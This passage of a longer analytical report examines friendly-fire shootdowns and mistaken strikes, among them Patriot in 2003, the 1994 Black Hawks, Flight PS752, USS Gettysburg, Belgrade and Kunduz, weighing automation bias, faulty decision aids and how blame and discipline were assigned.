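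The same system's missile identifications would be much more trustworthy in a heavy missile attack. With 1,000 missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean that the system mistook about one friendly aircraft for a missile for every 1,000 real missiles. The Board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited that kind of attack but was a poor match for the war in Iraq.

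Firing can still be reasonable when the label is probably wrong. Suppose that a real missile would kill 20 soldiers and a mistaken shot would kill two airmen. If the only choices are to fire or do nothing, firing saves lives on average whenever the chance of a real missile is above one in 11, or about 9%. A crew who knew that only 18% of labels were correct could therefore defend firing. Leaving the crew with only those two choices is harder to defend, because a data link or a quick check of the target's speed might have ruled out many of the false labels.

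### Makers, commanders and crews

The British board first criticized the software. The criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available around the world, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Programmers wrote the criteria into the system, but narrowing them for a particular war also required intelligence about the enemy. That intelligence is the commanders' responsibility, so the maker is not solely at fault.

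The maker's side had more warning of the underlying problem. Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft. Hawley found that software upgrades had not fully fixed this and that operators' training had not included the information. He also blamed the Army units and trainers who used Patriot, because they had gone along with the developers' lack of urgency after the 1991 Gulf War.

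Ding puts more weight on how the Army and Raytheon, the main contractor, developed the system. They settled the requirements first and tested the product with operators near the end, when it was too late to change the basic design. This plausibly explains why a known flaw survived, but Ding relies heavily on Hawley for the Patriot case, so the two accounts are not independent. American courts have rarely had to judge such decisions, partly because the law gives military contractors broad protection from lawsuits.

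Commanders had also been warned, in some cases only weeks before the shootdowns. Riggs was with the battalion in Kuwait before the invasion when a Raytheon employee burst into its operations centre, shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told him they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Riggs also saw an officer writing daily reports about false missiles, which the officer said were going to higher command. A battery in Jordan had met the same problem, but according to an Army report that Riggs quotes, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. White's father said the Army had not warned pilots either.

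IFF was another known weakness. The Board said that the encrypted mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. An Army briefing that Government Executive obtained gave one explanation for the poor performance, that too many queries could overload an aircraft's transponder. The briefing also found that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft. In the Tornado's case, planners of the return routes had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account.

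The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado bore a small share of the responsibility compared with these failures. They accepted a false label, but it met the approved criteria, the IFF query seemed to support it, and the rules allowed them to fire. The tactical director in the second case made a more specific mistake by giving an order without understanding its effect. But the system made that mistake easy, because an order to prepare had the same result as an order to fire.

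Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame for the loss of the Tornado. Central Command put more emphasis on the aircraft's failed transponder. The British board agreed that a working encrypted reply would have prevented the engagement, but a short delay probably would have too. Those who could have saved the aircraft were not necessarily equally at fault. The Patriot crew had about a minute to discover the error, while the programme office had known about the risk since the earlier tests.

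### Hawley's account of unwarranted trust

Hawley had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. One of the main contractor's engineers told him that they had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. That changed during the 1991 Gulf War, because crews could not engage ballistic missiles quickly enough without it.

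Hawley thought Patriot's apparent success in that war led to complacency and then to unwarranted trust. The Army used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Hawley had warned against relying on automation in air defence in a 1992 paper, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. In 2004, the general in charge of Army air defence asked him to investigate how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

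Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system", because the crew can override the machine in theory but do not know enough to tell when they should. The Army's own board of inquiry reached a similar view, criticising training that emphasised rote drills over judgement and finding Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Hawley had an interest in showing that his old warning was right, but his diagnosis is more credible because the Army's investigators broadly agreed.

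The phrase goes too far if it implies that the crews never used their judgement. Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks, yet Hawley counted only 11 engagements by US Patriot units, nine of them against real missiles. People must have decided not to fire at many of the false tracks, or kept the launchers on standby. According to Riggs, on the day after White's death the same battery's screen showed 15 missiles at once, and the battery had lost contact with the command centre. Its officers had authority to fire but held back because they no longer trusted the system.

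Hawley also diagnosed automation bias, and the term fits these cases better than it fits the *Vincennes*. Bias is still hard to show in the individual operators, because they had little contrary evidence and little time to look for more. The evidence is stronger for the Army as an organisation, which had years of test results showing that the labels could be wrong but kept teaching crews to trust them. Laboratory experiments can help separate bias from a lack of information or time, because researchers can control both of those.

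### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

Kahn and colleagues use Patriot and Aegis to illustrate how an organisation can cause automation bias. They describe the Army's approach to Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's approach to Aegis as biased towards the human. The shootdowns fit this contrast quite well, because the Patriot crews trusted the machine while the officers on the *Vincennes* trusted each other.

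The two services also organised the work differently. A Patriot battery's engagement crew was two soldiers in a compartment on a truck, and the one in charge could be a lieutenant. On an Aegis cruiser, a captain and senior officers worked with a large team in a control room. After 2003, the Army tried to give Patriot battalions a fire coordination centre, which Hawley compared to an Aegis cruiser's control room.

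A bigger team can help only if its members check different evidence. On the *Vincennes* and near Karbala, repetition made a false report more convincing. The comparison can't show how much the services' different cultures mattered, because the crews faced different threats. The Navy's approach hasn't prevented mistakes either. Task & Purpose reported that an Aegis cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, shot down an American jet in December 2024.

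### Discipline and reform

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* reports that nobody was charged or disciplined for the loss of the Tornado. This was because the investigation found that the Patriot crew had obeyed their rules. Central Command also disciplined no one over the F/A-18, even though its investigators found that soldiers had violated launch procedures. Its spokeswoman said only that discipline was not warranted.

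An Army board recommended a general officer reprimand for the tactical director, on the grounds that he had enough evidence to abort the interceptors in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, and the few seconds available support his view. It is unclear whether the Army issued the reprimand, and Central Command's statement does not settle the matter because such a reprimand can be administrative rather than disciplinary. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, said he did not hold the young soldiers responsible.

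In the first change after White's death, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, took away the crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley pointed out that this in effect took Patriot out of the war, because crews often could not have got permission in time to stop a ballistic missile. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so nobody was harmed by the restriction. Similar limits were still in force in 2017.

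Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a control the Army later added, called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. Like standby, it prevents automatic launches, but the operator consents to engaging a target instead of changing the state of a launcher. For the Tornado fleet, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure and a check after take-off that each aircraft was answering queries.

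Training changed less. The Army added scenarios based on the 2003 shootdowns and taught operators how to question the system's labels. But when it tested new Patriot software a few years later, crews in the exercises still shot down friendly aircraft too often. Hawley found that the request to release the software barely addressed these problems. In 2017 he wrote that training was still not much longer, that the Army moved people to other jobs before they became proficient, and that similar mistakes still occurred when tests departed from the script.

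## Three other shootdowns and their different punishments: 1994, 2020 and 2024

Nobody stood trial for the *Vincennes* or Patriot shootdowns, but two other mistaken shootdowns led to trials. After American helicopters were shot down over Iraq in 1994, the US Air Force prosecuted one radar-plane officer, and a court martial acquitted him. Iran sentenced ten members of its armed forces to prison over the downing of a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in 2020. When an American cruiser shot down an American jet in 2024, the Navy strongly criticised the ship's captain but kept any punishments secret.

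### The Black Hawks over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The helicopters were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser. The helicopters and the fighters belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, a coalition effort to protect Iraqi Kurds. The operation barred Iraqi aircraft from the area. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a report Congress requested from its audit office, the GAO, reviews how the military investigated the deaths.

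The F-15 pilots' job was to search the area before other aircraft entered, so they expected it to be empty. Nobody had told them the Black Hawks were already there. When their radars detected the helicopters, the pilots queried them by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no consistent reply. They twice reported the contacts to an AWACS, a radar plane controlling the mission from Turkish airspace. Its crew knew the Black Hawks had flown into the area, and they had electronic information about friendly aircraft near the contacts, but they did not tell the pilots. The helicopter crews were on a different radio frequency and could not hear the conversation.

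The rules then required the pilots to identify the helicopters by eye. Each pilot flew past once, at a speed, height and distance that made him unlikely to see their markings. The lead pilot took them for Hinds, Soviet-designed attack helicopters that Iraq used. The Black Hawks had fuel tanks mounted where a Hind carries weapons. The wingman had been unable to identify the helicopters but did not say so when the lead pilot asked him to confirm. Each pilot then fired one missile.

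The visual pass should have been an independent check on the electronics. But by then the pilots had reasons to expect an enemy: the area was supposed to be empty, the IFF check had been inconclusive, and the AWACS crew had mentioned no friendly helicopters. A quick look at a helicopter shaped like an enemy one could easily have confirmed what they already believed.

Nobody has established why the IFF failed. The president of the Air Force's accident board blamed the Black Hawk crews for using the wrong code. GAO called this erroneous, citing a later Air Force analysis. The analysis indicated that, with some of the settings the fighter pilots described, they should have received a reply whatever code the helicopters were using, but it could not explain why they didn't. The error mattered because it assigned the dead Army crews part of the blame for the Air Force's failure to recognise them.

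### Fourteen officers and one court martial

The accident board described a chain of events that began with the task force's failure to give its units clear guidance and ended with the pilots' mistakes. The defense secretary then told the relevant commands to decide whether anyone had broken military law. They investigated 14 officers, with these results:

| Officers | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AWACS senior director, who supervised the controllers | Court martial; acquitted |
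| Commander of the 963rd Air Control Squadron | Retired |
| Four others under the same command | Letters of reprimand, one of them as non-judicial punishment |
| Mission director on the ground | No action; judged blameless |
| Two F-15 pilots | Letters of reprimand |
| Commander of the task force | Letter of admonition; moved to a post without command |
| One other officer | Letter of admonition |
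| Director of operations for plans and policy | Letter of counselling; lost a medal |
| Two other task force officials | No action |

Captain Jim Wang, the man on trial, had not fired a missile or organised the operation, but the case against the AWACS crew was still substantial because they had the information that would have saved the helicopters. The crew argued that nobody had made the job clear. *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, quotes Wang as saying "No one is responsible" when investigators asked who was responsible for tracking the helicopters. The same article says that monitoring helicopters was the crew's task, but they did not believe it was. The crew should have known their orders, and their commanders should have checked that they did before sending them up.

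The Air Force chief of staff later found that several officers' performance evaluations had glossed over their failures, and he wrote letters of evaluation for seven people. He also barred the two pilots from flying duties for three years and three AWACS crew members from controlling aircraft for at least as long. These penalties were heavier than the original reprimands and applied to people whom no court had convicted.

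The officers who decided on discipline worked from an incomplete account. GAO found that the accident board had not discussed the pilots' duty to report unidentified aircraft to the airborne command element, an officer on the AWACS who could stop an attack. The board had also cited a senior commander's mistaken testimony that this officer had no such authority. About a week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots pursuing an Iraqi aircraft had at first ignored the command element's order to break off, and the director of operations had reminded the fighter pilots of their duty to report. The board, which had 42 days to finish its work, did not know about the reminder.

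Task force officials also told GAO that the pilots had no reason to hurry, because the helicopters threatened nobody. One official thought that rivalry with F-16 pilots might have made them too eager to shoot. This evidence makes the pilots look worse, but it also shows that their commanders already knew of a discipline problem. The Department of Defense replied that the omissions would not have changed the board president's conclusions. That may be true of the conclusions about what caused the shootdown, but GAO thought the missing facts could have been useful in deciding on discipline.

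The defense secretary paid the families of the foreigners who were killed. The House Subcommittee on Immigration and Claims later held a hearing on two bills to pay the American victims' families comparable sums.

### Ukraine International Flight 752

In the early hours of 8 January 2020, Iran fired missiles at American positions in Iraq. It put its air defences on high alert for a counterattack but kept the airspace over Tehran open. That morning, a Revolutionary Guards crew with a Tor-M1, a mobile short-range missile launcher, shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it took off for Kyiv. All 176 people on board died.

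Iran's civil aviation authority published its first detailed account that July. As WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020) explained, the military had cleared the airliner to take off, but the missile crew had moved their launcher without realigning its radar. The operator detected the airliner but did not recognise it as the cleared flight. According to Echo Live's *Iran blames misalignment and bad communication for shooting down Ukrainian jet*, the crew could not communicate with their command centre and fired twice without permission. AIN's *Iran says air defense system failings caused PS752 shootdown* (2020) reported that the airliner's transponder was working and that air traffic control was receiving its signals.

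The misalignment was 105 degrees, so the launcher could detect an aircraft but show it in the wrong direction. A target to the southeast, at a bearing of 135 degrees, would appear at 240 degrees, roughly southwest. Tehran's main airport was southeast of the launcher, and Iraq lay in the direction of the false bearing. An airliner climbing away from the airport could therefore look like something arriving from Iraq, where an American attack was most likely to begin.

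The lost communications should have prevented the launch. In Iran's account, as Forensic Team's *Operator Action #1* notes, the operator had to contact a coordination centre to verify the target and get approval, so he had no authority to fire if he couldn't reach it. American doctrine, by contrast, lets a unit that is cut off from headquarters decide for itself.

### Canada's reply

Iran's final report, issued in March 2021, attributed the shootdown to a series of unanticipated errors by the operator. Canada, which had lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, assembled a team of civil servants to examine the evidence, including classified intelligence. The team's report, *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (Global Affairs Canada, 2021), accepted much of Iran's account of what the operator did. The launcher's specifications were consistent with a misalignment, and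 the team had no information contradicting the claim that he fired without approval. They thought he had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target.

Canada disagreed about everyone else's responsibility. The team concluded that senior Iranian officials had put missile units on high alert beside an international airport without closing the airspace or warning the airlines. Iran's one precaution was to require military approval before each take-off, which could protect an airliner only if the missile crews knew which flights had approval. *Command and Control Failures*, a chapter of the Canadian report, says that a military coordination centre had civilian radar data and the details of Flight 752, but that Iran never showed whether anyone passed them to the launcher.

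The Forensic Team also thought that the operator's immediate superiors should have noticed an error as large as 105 degrees. The launcher had been operating for six hours, and the misalignment would have shifted every target by the same angle. Four other airliners had taken off from the airport immediately before Flight 752. If the crew had tracked any of them and compared its position with another radar, the difference would have been obvious.

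The case against senior officials is strongest on the open airspace, because no missile operator could have closed it. The evidence about the chain of command is weaker. The team had no access to Iranian witnesses or the crash site, and it inferred that command and control had failed partly on the grounds that a working system would have prevented the shootdown. In *Remarks*, his statement as Canada's foreign minister, Garneau (2021) blamed officials "at the highest levels". But Iran Times (2021) reported that he acknowledged the team could not reach a different conclusion from Iran's official explanation of human error. Both explanations can be true, because an operator can make a fatal mistake in a situation that his superiors have made dangerous.

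Iran rejected the report. According to Iran International, an Iranian official named Baharvand said Canada had no authority under international law to conduct its own investigation, and pointed out that the Canadians had found no evidence of a premeditated attack.

### The Iranian sentences and the states' claims

On 16 April 2023, Iran's judiciary announced that a military court in Tehran had convicted ten people. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that the commander of the Tor launcher was sentenced to 13 years, ten of them enforceable, and the others to one to three years each. Persian Heritage's *Iran* adds that two people who had helped operate the launcher received one year each. The other shorter sentences went to other personnel and air-defence officers. The judiciary did not name any of the ten, and the verdicts could be appealed.

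The commander's 13-year sentence consisted of three years for the involuntary manslaughter of 176 people and ten for ignoring protocol and for the scale of the consequences, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Iran sentences 10 airmen to prison over downed Ukraine airliner*. The judiciary said on its website that he had acted on a "misplaced belief that the discovered target was hostile", according to *Iran Sentences 10 Military Members To Prison*. The court therefore seems to have accepted that he made an honest mistake about the aircraft, but not that this excused firing without permission. This distinction is sensible because requiring permission is meant to catch honest mistakes.

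Outsiders cannot check whether the evidence supported the verdict. The judiciary said the court had held 20 hearings, but Human Rights Watch said the trial lacked any transparency. *Families Of Flight PS752 Victims Criticize Iran's Judiciary For 'Show Trial'* reports that the victims' association complained that the court sat in closed session, did not establish who the defendants were and spared the commanders most responsible. Iran also offered each bereaved family $150,000, according to DW's *Iran jails 10 troops for downing Ukrainian airliner* (2023).

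Canada said in 2021 that it would negotiate with Iran for reparations and consider going to the International Court of Justice if the talks failed. In July 2023, Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom brought a case against Iran there under the Montreal Convention of 1971, a treaty against attacks on civil aviation. They argue that Iran failed to prevent the shootdown and then failed to investigate and prosecute it fairly, so the military trial is part of the dispute. Because the treaty deals with intentional attacks, the operator's mistaken belief may matter in this case too.

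The same four countries took a separate complaint to ICAO's council in January 2024. The council rejected Iran's objection to its jurisdiction in March 2025, and Iran appealed to the World Court a month later. At that point, neither body had decided whether Iran had broken its obligations.

### USS *Gettysburg*

Early on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles launched by the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel movement that had attacked the ships that night. The two men in the first jet ejected just before a missile hit it, and rescuers recovered them. The other missile passed one or two aircraft-lengths behind the second jet. American forces have made similar mistakes since. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of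 Hormuz* (2026) reported that another US aircraft had caused the loss of an F-16 on 4 December 2026.

The Navy released a redacted version of its 152-page investigation in December 2025. Several of the systems that should have identified the jets for the *Gettysburg* were unreliable, whereas the main combat system on the *Vincennes* had held the right information. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes sailors who told investigators that IFF replies appeared late, did not appear, or failed to match the tracks that ships shared. Link 16, the radio network over which aircraft report their positions, had also worked badly for weeks. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) says that it was down for about three hours that evening.

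A Navy official told The War Zone that the problem with IFF extended beyond the *Gettysburg* and even beyond cruisers. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new team had taken over in the control room while the jets were returning and did not know the IFF was malfunctioning. A missing reply is even weaker evidence than usual that an aircraft is hostile when the equipment is losing replies from friendly aircraft. The team also believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. Investigators thought that other information should still have shown that the jets were friendly.

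Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more technical explanation in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, about nine months before the Navy released its investigation. He wrote that the ship was supposed to destroy anything it could not positively identify as friendly, and that its missile system automatically queried a target and would not fire if it got a valid encrypted reply. A fault that lost such replies would remove this last safeguard without the crew noticing. Eyer also wrote that one operator had recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but that the message had got stuck in the computer.

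Eyer blamed the Navy office that supplied the software for delivering it with serious faults and not telling the ship about them. He relied on unnamed sources. The Navy's later statements confirm that Aegis had an IFF fault across the fleet, but not that anyone knew how serious it was and failed to warn the crew.

### The captain, the fleet commander and the secret penalties

The *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the carrier's strike group but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it. The ship had not taken part in planning that day's attack on the Houthis. One strike group official told investigators that the ships had needed more than a two-day exercise together, because they never had time to learn from what went wrong. These matters were largely for officers above the captain to decide.

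Those aboard the carrier also had a chance to intervene. Air Force Times reports that someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The *Gettysburg* had meanwhile targeted a third jet but did not fire.

Investigators put most of the blame on the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), they called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and criticised people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology. They held that Hodges could have understood and reduced the weaknesses in his equipment and crew. This standard is demanding because a captain must know when a decision aid has become unreliable, as well as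 what it displays. It is fair for the faults sailors had been seeing for weeks, but much less fair for any software defects the Navy had not disclosed.

The finding is also harsher than the one on Captain Rogers of the *Vincennes*, although Hodges had worse equipment. The quality of the information alone does not easily explain why the Navy judged the two men differently.

Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, wrote in it that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the strike group, given the state of its equipment and training. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists poor joint training, a lack of cohesion and the crew's failure to challenge mistakes forcefully, but leaves out the IFF and Aegis faults.

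It is unclear whether the Navy punished Hodges. Some reports say he was "relieved" in January 2025, which in naval usage can mean either a dismissal or an ordinary handover. *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025) quotes officials who said he was leaving on schedule, after nearly two years in command. By contrast, the Navy publicly removed the *Truman*'s captain after the carrier collided with a merchant ship that February.

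The Navy redacted the names and penalties from the *Gettysburg* investigation. A senior official insisted that it had taken "accountability actions" but, Task & Purpose reported, said he felt no obligation to publish the results. Secrecy can protect junior sailors from public anger, but it also prevents anyone outside the Navy from comparing their treatment with that of the captain or the fleet commander. Investigators found that accounts from some of the airmen had reached social media because the crews were upset at an apparent lack of accountability.

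### What the trials revealed about senior officers

Wang's court martial had to decide only whether one captain was guilty, not whether the generals had run the operation well. A defendant in Wang's position has good reason to expose his superiors' mistakes, and the trial left transcripts that GAO could study. But the public still does not know why he was the only one to stand trial. Separate commands considered the cases of the AWACS officers and the pilots. The Department of Defense refused to let GAO interview the officers who had investigated the suspected offences and decided what to do about them, arguing that this would endanger the independence of military justice. GAO found no evidence of improper influence over those decisions, but without the interviews it could not rule it out.

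The Iranian trial probably hid more. The longest sentence was for ignoring protocol, and a court can establish that offence without asking why the airspace was open or why the launcher had lost contact with its command centre. The court also convicted air-defence officers outside the launcher's crew, but without their names or ranks, outsiders can't tell whether they include the people who made those decisions. Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, called the junior personnel "scapegoats", which they could be even if they were guilty, if nobody more senior was prosecuted.

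The *Gettysburg* investigation revealed more about senior officers' failures than the Iranian trial did, without any public prosecution. Wikoff might have been less frank if prosecutors could have used his statement to convict him. But nobody knows whether the admiral's admission had any consequences for him, so it does not show that he was held accountable.

The changes made after the Black Hawk shootdown are better evidence of what commanders could have done. Within 24 hours, they had changed the rules of engagement, spelled out the AWACS crew's responsibilities in more detail and added helicopter flight times to the daily mission list. The need for such changes is easier to see after an accident, so their speed does not prove that anyone had been negligent. But the F-15 pilots had not known that the Black Hawks were there, and commanders could have told them simply by including the helicopters'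 flight times on that list.

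## Official findings on mistaken ground strikes: Belgrade, Kunduz and Kabul

An attack on a building or vehicle usually leaves more time for checking than air defence does, so haste is a weaker excuse for mistakes. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Representative Julian Dixon told a congressional hearing that a pilot who picks the wrong target under fire deserves compassion, but that a mistake made over weeks of planning "demands that we do better". American forces later also struck a hospital in Kunduz and a car in Kabul by mistake.

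| Strike | Deaths | Decision aid | Penalties | Most senior person penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, 7 May 1999 | 3 | Databases that listed the embassy at an old address | One CIA employee fired; six others warned or reprimanded | A senior CIA official |
| Kunduz, 3 October 2015 | 42 | A gunship's targeting system, which eventually pointed to the right building | Administrative action against 16 service members | A general |
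| Kabul, 29 August 2021 | 10 | Drone video, which analysts misread | None | Nobody |

### How the embassy became a target

During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, the CIA proposed bombing the headquarters of the Yugoslav Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which helped supply the Yugoslav military. The CIA had its street address, 2 Bulevar Umetnosti, but satellite-guided bombs need coordinates. *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (Pickering, 1999), the American explanation to the Chinese government, describes how an intelligence officer tried to work out the coordinates. The officer found three buildings with known addresses about a mile to the east and drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti. This method works only if house numbers run the same way on each street. They didn't, and the building the officer picked was the Chinese embassy, about 300 metres from the directorate.

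Soldiers learn this technique for finding the approximate location of distant places, and it is far too imprecise for aiming bombs. But the target file contained only the resulting coordinates, which looked as exact as any others. The CIA's director, Tenet (1999), in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, told Congress that agency staff had reviewed the proposal at three meetings without discussing the method. The CIA had never before assembled a target file entirely on its own and had no written procedures for doing so. The deputy defense secretary, Hamre (1999), in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, said that senior officers would have questioned the location if the file had described the method. He was speaking in hindsight, however, and he also admitted that they did not normally ask how analysts had located a target.

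A no-strike database, which lists places that forces must not attack, should have exposed the mistake. China had moved its embassy in 1996, but the American databases still listed the old site, some four miles away. Nobody had updated them, although American diplomats had visited the new building, its address was in the phone book, and a 1997 intelligence report gave it correctly. The target and no-strike databases also shared information, so both contained the old address and comparing them could not reveal the error.

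Staff at the US European Command also compared the coordinates in the target file with those that a mapping analyst had entered in the database for the same target. The two were bound to match unless someone had made a typing mistake, so the check could not show that the coordinates belonged to the wrong building. Planners did notice a sports facility nearby, and they scheduled the attack for around midnight, when the facility would be empty.

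The agency's leaders already knew the databases were poor. Two months before the bombing, Tenet had issued a secret paper that made better databases for the military one of his main concerns, according to *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000). He told Congress afterwards that managers often cut database work first when money was short. Embassies got especially little attention because analysts built the databases to catalogue targets.

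### The officer who doubted the target

One CIA officer suspected that the target was the wrong building. Targeting was not part of his job, but he learned of the proposal by chance and remembered reading that the directorate was a block away. On 4 May he telephoned an officer in Naples responsible for the target, and that evening he found information that supported his memory. He was unable to pass it on before leaving for two days of training, and Tenet did not explain why. The officer did not yet know that the building was on the bombing list.

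He found out when he returned on 7 May, hours before the attack. He could not reach the same officer in Naples, and another told him the bomber was already on its way. He tried to explain his doubts. The people in Europe said later they had understood him to mean that the building belonged to the directorate but might not be its headquarters. In that case, it would still have been a lawful target.

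A B-2 bomber from Missouri then dropped five 2,000-pound bombs on the embassy, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring 20 other people. The crew could not have recognised the building at night from their altitude, and Pickering said they bore no responsibility. This is the clearest case so far in which the operators did everything correctly but had the wrong target.

Dixon warned against giving too much weight to the telephone calls, which make the accident look easy to prevent. Even if the officer had stopped the attack, he argued, the targeting process would still have been defective. The CIA had no regular way for an employee with relevant knowledge to challenge a target, so the embassy's safety depended on one man's memory and on whether he could reach the right person by telephone.

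### How the CIA disciplined its staff

Hamre and Tenet accepted responsibility on behalf of their organisations but applied different standards to individuals. Hamre said the Pentagon should punish intentional wrongdoing and respond to honest mistakes by fixing its procedures. Under this standard, nobody could be punished for the strike because nobody had meant to hit an embassy.

The CIA asked instead whether its employees had done their jobs properly, a test a person can fail without intending any harm. Its inspector general investigated, and an accountability board then considered penalties. In the CIA's *IG Investigation of Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), the board asked for more facts before passing judgement. Its questions included who normally reviewed the work, whether anyone had mentioned uncertainty about the location, and why one employee had not told his supervisor on the day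 of the bombing about a conversation suggesting the target might be wrong.

In April 2000 the CIA fired one employee and punished six others. The Independent's *CIA fires official over Chinese Embassy bombing* reported that the six included a senior official and four managers, with penalties ranging from oral warnings to letters of reprimand. Swan (2000), in *CIA-EMBASSY*, described the fired employee as mid-level and said the reprimands blocked raises and promotions for a year. Tenet praised the officer who had raised the alarm. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000) reported that eight CIA officers were sanctioned instead of seven, a difference that remains unexplained.

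A lawyer for one of the reprimanded men called them scapegoats for a faulty system. Another officer joined a lawsuit against the CIA, claiming that his boss could have prevented the bombing by consulting people who knew Belgrade. According to the Associated Press' *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable* (2001), his lawyers said the agency had falsely blamed him and other mid- and lower-ranking staff.

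Whoever used a rough field technique to aim bombs, without warning anyone, made a serious professional mistake, even though the system was also faulty. Managers were responsible for the missing procedures and neglected databases, and the CIA did punish several of them. The scapegoat complaint is more convincing as a criticism of the agency's leadership and the Pentagon. Tenet kept his post, although he had said that the ultimate responsibility for the intelligence failure was his. Hamre had called the bombing the Defense Department's error, but all of the announced penalties were at the CIA.

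### Kunduz: the crew overrules a correct location

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity, had given American officials the coordinates of its trauma centre in the Afghan city of Kunduz, and the military had entered them correctly in its no-strike database. But the people about to fire could not readily consult the database.

On the night of 3 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship, which circles a target and fires on it from the side, was supporting American special forces and Afghan troops against the Taliban in Kunduz. It had taken off 69 minutes early in response to an urgent call, before its crew had received information about protected sites. Its satellite radio then failed, so headquarters could not send the information during the flight.

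Soon after the gunship arrived, someone fired a surface-to-air missile at it, and it moved several miles away. Afghan forces passed the correct coordinates of a Taliban-held building to the American commander on the ground, and a controller relayed them to the crew. According to the official account quoted by KPBS (2016), when the crew entered the coordinates, the targeting system wrongly pointed to an open field because of the aircraft's distance. The crew then looked for a building that matched the Afghans' description and found the hospital, about 400 metres from the intended target.

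When the gunship returned to a closer orbit, the system pointed to the correct building. The crew discussed the target with the ground commander and the controller, then turned the weapons back to the hospital. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* says the hospital broadly matched the description. Investigators also found that it had no internationally recognised medical symbol that the crew could readily see at night.

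This was close to the opposite of automation bias. It resembles the altitude error on the *Vincennes*, where officers believed their colleagues over an accurate display, but the gunship's crew had a better excuse for distrusting their system, because they had just watched it point to an empty field. Nothing suggests that the crew understood that distance had caused the failure and that the problem would go away once they flew closer.

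That explains why they doubted the coordinates, but it does not justify firing. A spoken description that "generally" fits a large building is weak evidence, since it may fit many others. The coordinates and the description pointed to different places, so at least one was wrong. The safest response was to hold fire until someone had explained the discrepancy.

General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, told reporters in November 2015 that the crew had radioed the coordinates of the hospital in Kunduz to headquarters about a minute before firing. The headquarters staff had access to the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates matched an entry on it. A computer could have made this comparison almost instantly.

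The gunship opened fire at about 2:08 a.m. MSF staff began calling American officials 11 minutes later, but the message had to pass through several levels of command, and the attack continued until about 2:38. Investigators called several service members' response during the attack inadequate. Red River Radio (2016) reported that, according to MSF, the attack lasted more than an hour. The investigation found at least 30 dead, and MSF later raised the number to 42. Central Command did not verify the count independently and relied mainly on MSF for casualty figures.

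### Sixteen penalties and no trial

Campbell concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but not that they had committed a war crime, a term that Central Command said typically applies only to intentional acts. Nobody faced a court martial, according to *Pentagon says Afghan hospital strike not a war crime; 16 soldiers disciplined* (Eckel, 2016).

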